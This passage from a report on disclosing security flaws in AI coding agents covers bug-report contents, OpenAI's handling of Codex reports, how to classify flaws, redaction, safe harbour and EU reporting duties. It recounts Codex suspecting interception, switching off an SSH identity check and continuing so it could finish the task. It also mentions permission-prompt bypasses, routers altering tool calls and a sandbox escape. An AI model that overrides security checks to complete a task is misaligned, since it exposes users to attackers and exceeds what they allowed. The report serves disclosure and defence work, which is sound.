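Nußer's findings on Codex went to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for clients. OpenAI reproduced and confirmed the behaviour. When HvS last updated its post, on 9 March 2026, OpenAI had only partly solved the problem. Nußer gives no date for the report and no CVE number, so readers can't tell how long OpenAI had to respond or whether it classed the behaviour as a vulnerability.

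### What a report on an agent should contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, requires an ordinary bug report to include the type and severity of the flaw, its location, the steps to reproduce it, and proof such as scripts or recordings. Each report should cover one flaw and mention any plans for publication. Anthropic's newer bounty rules exclude reports of weak TLS settings without a working demonstration, so a report on interception needs one.

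Such a report works well for software that responds the same way every time. A report on an agent needs more.

| Addition | What the vendor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Agent release, model, operating system, installation method and date | Run the same version, or find the update that changed the behaviour |
| Permission mode, sandbox setting and other changed settings | Check whether the behaviour also occurs under the defaults |
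| Attacker position, and the certificates and host keys the machine trusted | Tell an overridden check from a forged page that passed the check |
| Number of attempts and the outcome of each | Estimate how often the behaviour occurs |
| Full transcript, with secrets replaced | See what the model knew when it acted |
| Control run without the attack | Separate the effect of the attack from the agent's habits |
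| Harmless reproduction | Repeat the test without putting anyone at risk |

The number of attempts matters because a vendor may try an attack only a few times. If the attack succeeds 20% of the time, all five of a vendor's attempts will fail in about 33% of cases (0.8<sup>5</sup>). The vendor would then honestly report that it could not reproduce the behaviour.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers attacker text that hijacks a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Six successes in ten attempts would appear to qualify, but that result is consistent with any true rate from about 26% to 88%. The threshold is also a poor fit for network attacks, because an attack that succeeds only 10% of the time can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it.

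A harmless reproduction of the attack could be a container with a local server that acts as the attacker and a payload that creates an empty file. It is more useful if it includes the model's recorded responses, because the vendor can replay them to test the program separately from the model. Without the recording, the attack may fail only because the model has changed, and the vendor may wrongly conclude that the program is safe.

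### Five other reports on Codex

Five other reports on Codex have better-documented dates. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability* describes the earliest. BeyondTrust, another security company, sent its report on 16 December 2025, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. hasamba's forum summary in *AI Security* gives the dates of OpenAI's fixes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) covered the publication.

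*When a Web Search Becomes a Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes what happened to a report from the security company Cymulate. The other two reports went through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. OpenAI had fixed the flaw described in *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026), but not the one in *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026).

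| Reporter | Reported | OpenAI's response | Published | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | 7 August 2025 | Fix on 20 August | 1 December 2025 | 116 |
| BeyondTrust | 16 December 2025 | Fixes on 23 December, 22 January and 30 January | 30 March 2026 | 104 |
| Cymulate | 19 February 2026 | Closed as "Not Reproducible" on 28 April | 20 May 2026 | 90 |
| Zero Day Initiative, April advisory | 24 February 2026 | Reproduced by 6 April, rejected on 13 April | 28 April 2026 | 63 |
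| Zero Day Initiative, September advisory | 2 June 2026 | Fix and CVE number | 10 September 2026 | 100 |

BeyondTrust's case shows why researchers wait after the first fix. OpenAI issued a hotfix within a week, then added further fixes over the next five weeks. If BeyondTrust had published at Christmas, before those fixes were finished, attackers could have looked for whatever the hotfix had missed.

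Cymulate and OpenAI disagreed about whether the planted file ran. OpenAI said it did not run when they tested the current development version of Codex. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that it did run on three Windows machines with the standard installation, and that the problem persisted on 19 May. Both could be right, because the development version may already have differed from the one users had. Random variation in the model can't easily explain the disagreement, since the disputed step happened as Codex started. Testing the same numbered release would probably have settled the matter quickly.

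A finding that depends on the model is harder to confirm or rule out. OpenAI closed Cymulate's report 68 days after receiving it, and a vendor may replace its default model in that time. A failed reproduction on the new model would hold for new users but not for anyone still running the older one.

The April advisory from the Zero Day Initiative records a dispute with OpenAI about settings. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour after 41 days and one round of clarification. A week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not want a reward and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI then said the flaw was "not in the default Codex product surface". Four days later, the Zero Day Initiative announced that it would publish.

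A bounty's scope determines who gets paid and is a poor guide to which users are at risk. OpenAI's remark about defaults is a better argument and would justify a lower priority, because fewer people are exposed if they have to turn a feature on first. Those who do turn it on still need to know how to protect themselves, and the only mitigation in the advisory is to restrict use of the product.

These cases can't show how OpenAI usually handles reports, because researchers are more likely to publicise a serious flaw or a dispute than a routine exchange. The table also includes no other vendor for comparison.

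### Vulnerability, model weakness or accepted risk

Vendors and researchers disagree about how to classify unsafe behaviour in a permissive mode, such as the one Nußer used. The classification can determine which team receives the report and whether users see a CVE number.

Anthropic's bounty policy holds the user responsible in one such case. In auto-accept-edits mode, Claude Code can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then execute that file. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user turned the mode on. Its documentation also makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands. OpenAI does not assign CVE numbers to misconfigurations. The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the mode works as described. Some developers run agents in disposable containers and want no interruptions, and no vendor can let an agent run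 code without review and also guarantee the result.

This argument holds only if the user has consented, and Anthropic has recognised that limit. According to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33068*, a malicious repository could put Claude Code into a permissive mode before the user saw the usual trust prompt. The flaw received a CVE number, and Anthropic patched it. Vendors and researchers can therefore agree that a permissive mode the user never chose is a vulnerability, though they disagree about how much a user accepts by choosing one.

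The strongest argument for treating the Codex results as a vulnerability is that the user gave up only approval prompts. Someone who lets an agent run commands unreviewed has not obviously agreed that it may ignore a server's failure to prove its identity. The agent program could enforce that identity check in every mode without adding prompts, so the convenience does not require the risk. Nußer describes the main problem as Codex compromising security for a chance of completing the task. A vendor could reply that switching off the check is a command option like any other, and that the user agreed not to review those.

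The third classification treats the behaviour as a weakness of the model. Anthropic's bounty excludes model content and responses, and OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. Both companies direct these reports elsewhere. This makes technical sense because a CVE record usually tells users which version to install, but a fault in the model may have no line of code to patch. Training can make the behaviour rarer without proving that it has gone, and the provider can change the model without changing the program's version number.

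But the examples in these exclusions mostly concern what a model writes, and a coding agent executes some of what its model writes. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers some of the resulting harm. It includes hijacking by attacker text, as well as other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. SecurityWeek lists Codex among the products covered. Nußer's weather attack might qualify as hijacking. The SSH attack contained no attacker text, so it could qualify only as another harmful action. OpenAI may also move a report between its safety and security programmes, so a tester should ask which team has it.

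All three descriptions fit Nußer's repository test. The model retried without the check, the program allowed it, and the user had turned off the prompts. A report that states these facts separately shows each party what it can change, however the vendor classifies the problem.

The case for a vulnerability is strongest when an agent breaks a documented limit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Accept Edits mode approves file edits and a fixed set of file commands, but still asks the user about other shell commands. Fu and colleagues recorded no denials in their tests of this mode. If the prompt failed in those tests, the user had not accepted the risk. Anthropic accepts reports of commands that bypass the permission prompt, but in May 2026 it was working on a broad fix for these bypasses and warned that it would probably close many new reports as duplicates.

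### When no single vendor owns the flaw

Some flaws affect agents from several companies. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* covers one that affected four. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each company affected. This works if all of them fix the flaw at about the same time. Otherwise, the first company to publish a fix shows attackers where to look in the other products.

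CERT/CC warns that a flaw is more likely to leak when more parties know about it and when it is kept secret for longer. It recommends considering a coordinator when many vendors are involved. A researcher and four vendors form ten pairs that might need to talk, but a coordinator can instead talk to each of the five. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but its rule against telling third parties makes no exception for a coordinator, so a tester should ask Anthropic before involving one.

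Routers are a harder case because an agent that executes a tool call altered by a router is working as designed. Several parties could reduce the risk, and each could reasonably say that another is responsible.

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Enforce permission modes in the program, and warn users who enter a custom model address |
| Provider | Sign tool calls and cancel leaked keys |
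| Maker of router software | Fix flaws such as the one that exposed LiteLLM's provider keys |
| Marketplace or hosting company | Remove a router caught tampering |
| Router's customer | Stop using the router and replace exposed credentials |

A tester can send each party a short report on the part it controls. Tool calls carry no proof of where they came from, and this has no quick fix, so a long embargo would achieve little. Developers can already protect themselves by connecting directly to the provider.

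When a router is being used to steal, a private report to its operator may only warn the thief. CERT/CC treats exploitation by real attackers as a strong reason to disclose sooner. The tester could first alert the marketplace and any provider whose keys were exposed, then publish soon afterwards. Naming the router requires care, though, because another router further along the chain may have altered the response, in which case the accusation could ruin an honest reseller while the attacker continues to operate.

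### Whether to release the code

Liu and colleagues withheld Mine, the proxy they used to attack four agents. ClawTrap and SIDEL published code, as did Luo and colleagues.

Withholding Mine denies less skilled attackers a tool that already produces valid altered calls for four agents. It probably does little to stop a determined router operator, who can already read and rewrite every response. It also prevents other researchers from checking the published compatibility figures or repeating the test on newer releases, which is a considerable drawback because coding agents change so often.

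The case for releasing SIDEL is stronger, because its recordings and paired replays are mainly useful for measurement. ClawTrap uses a component of a common inspection tool, so an attacker could build something similar. Luo and colleagues propose a defence as well as an attack, and outsiders need working code to look for weaknesses in their signing scheme. A release can't be taken back, so a team that is unsure could start by publishing the recorder, the scoring code and a harmless payload, and share the attack component only with vendors and other testers.

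Researchers face the same choice with written details. The Zero Day Initiative described the unfixed Codex flaw in a few sentences, without steps to reproduce it. Kalendarov and colleagues published the steps of their attack, the text it used and advice on protection, and invited readers to try it. OpenAI had told them that the attack did not work, so they had good reason to want outside confirmation. But their post also gave attackers the instructions while, by the researchers' own account, the attack still worked. An independent coordinator could have tested it privately, and CERT/CC lists disputes between researchers and vendors as one reason to involve a coordinator.

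### Redacting videos and transcripts

A published video or transcript should let readers judge the agent's behaviour without letting them copy the attack or learn anyone's secrets. The tester should remove:

- passwords, access keys and session tokens
- names, account details, addresses and private code belonging to anyone who did not agree to publication
- the payload, the interception settings and the address of the attacking server
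- commands that would work if copied, with a plain description in their place

Secrets are easy to miss when redacting a log, because a password that appears once in a file may appear again in dozens of later requests. Replacing it with the same label each time lets readers follow it through the log. The tester should also revoke every real credential, since redaction can fail. In a video, secrets may appear in a window title or notification for only a few frames. A solid block hides them more reliably than a blur.

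A report should keep the agent's version, permission mode, warnings, timestamps and failed attempts, along with the model's explanation for its choice. In Nußer's repository test, that explanation shows that Codex suspected interception and continued anyway. Nußer's post also includes the commands that Codex ran and describes a step that keeps the victim from noticing the attack. Hiding the commands would have protected little because they use standard options, but readers did not need the concealment step to understand the result.

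A tester can keep the unredacted original and publish its hash. If someone later disputes the redacted version, a trusted third party can check the original against the hash to confirm that the original has not changed.

### Legal protection for testers

Many vendors offer a safe harbour, which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* defines as a provision that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research it considers to be in good faith and within its guidelines. Researchers may not compromise other people's accounts, exploit a flaw further than is necessary to prove it exists, or keep any data they collect. They also may not threaten to disclose a flaw or demand payment for their silence.

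A vendor can waive only its own legal claims. Someone who intercepts their own laptop's traffic through their own access point is fairly safe legally. On a café's network, the same equipment could capture strangers' messages, and wiretapping laws may apply regardless of what the vendor has promised. Decoy operators face a similar problem with people who never consented. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires tests of tools connected to its agents to comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

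Research on model behaviour has weaker protection in some places. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the country's main computer crime law. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes HackerOne's response, a safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties make claims over authorised work. Interception tests probably fit the older protections better than most AI research does, because they examine a familiar security failure even when a model causes it.

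Testers can have legal protection even when their report doesn't qualify for a bounty. In a 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI did not accept reports of model problems through Bugcrowd but still offered safe harbour to people who studied them under its policy. Testers should therefore check a vendor's reward rules and legal promises separately.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which presumably include downloadable coding agents. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that a malicious actor has used, in products available in the EU. They must also report severe incidents that affect the security of these products, such as an attacker putting malicious code into a product's update channel.

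The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires the manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

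The reporting duty will apply from 11 December 2027 to open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects without being their manufacturer (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and its platform passes each report to the national response teams concerned.

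Independent testers have no duty to report under these rules. According to the Act's introductory text, flaws found through good-faith testing should also be exempt from mandatory notification, so a report like Nußer's would not trigger the 24-hour deadline. Evidence that a criminal had used the same behaviour against a Codex user might trigger it. In that case, the dispute over permissive modes could have legal consequences, because a company that attributes the behaviour to the user's settings may conclude that its product has no flaw to report.

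The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 closely resembles the Act's example of a severe incident but happened six months before the reporting duty began. The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA, although the new platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. A required report need not end an embargo, because the national team that receives it can delay passing it on while researchers and the manufacturer coordinate disclosure. ComplexDiscovery notes that, as written, the Act's fines apply only from 11 December 2027, fifteen months after the reporting duty began.
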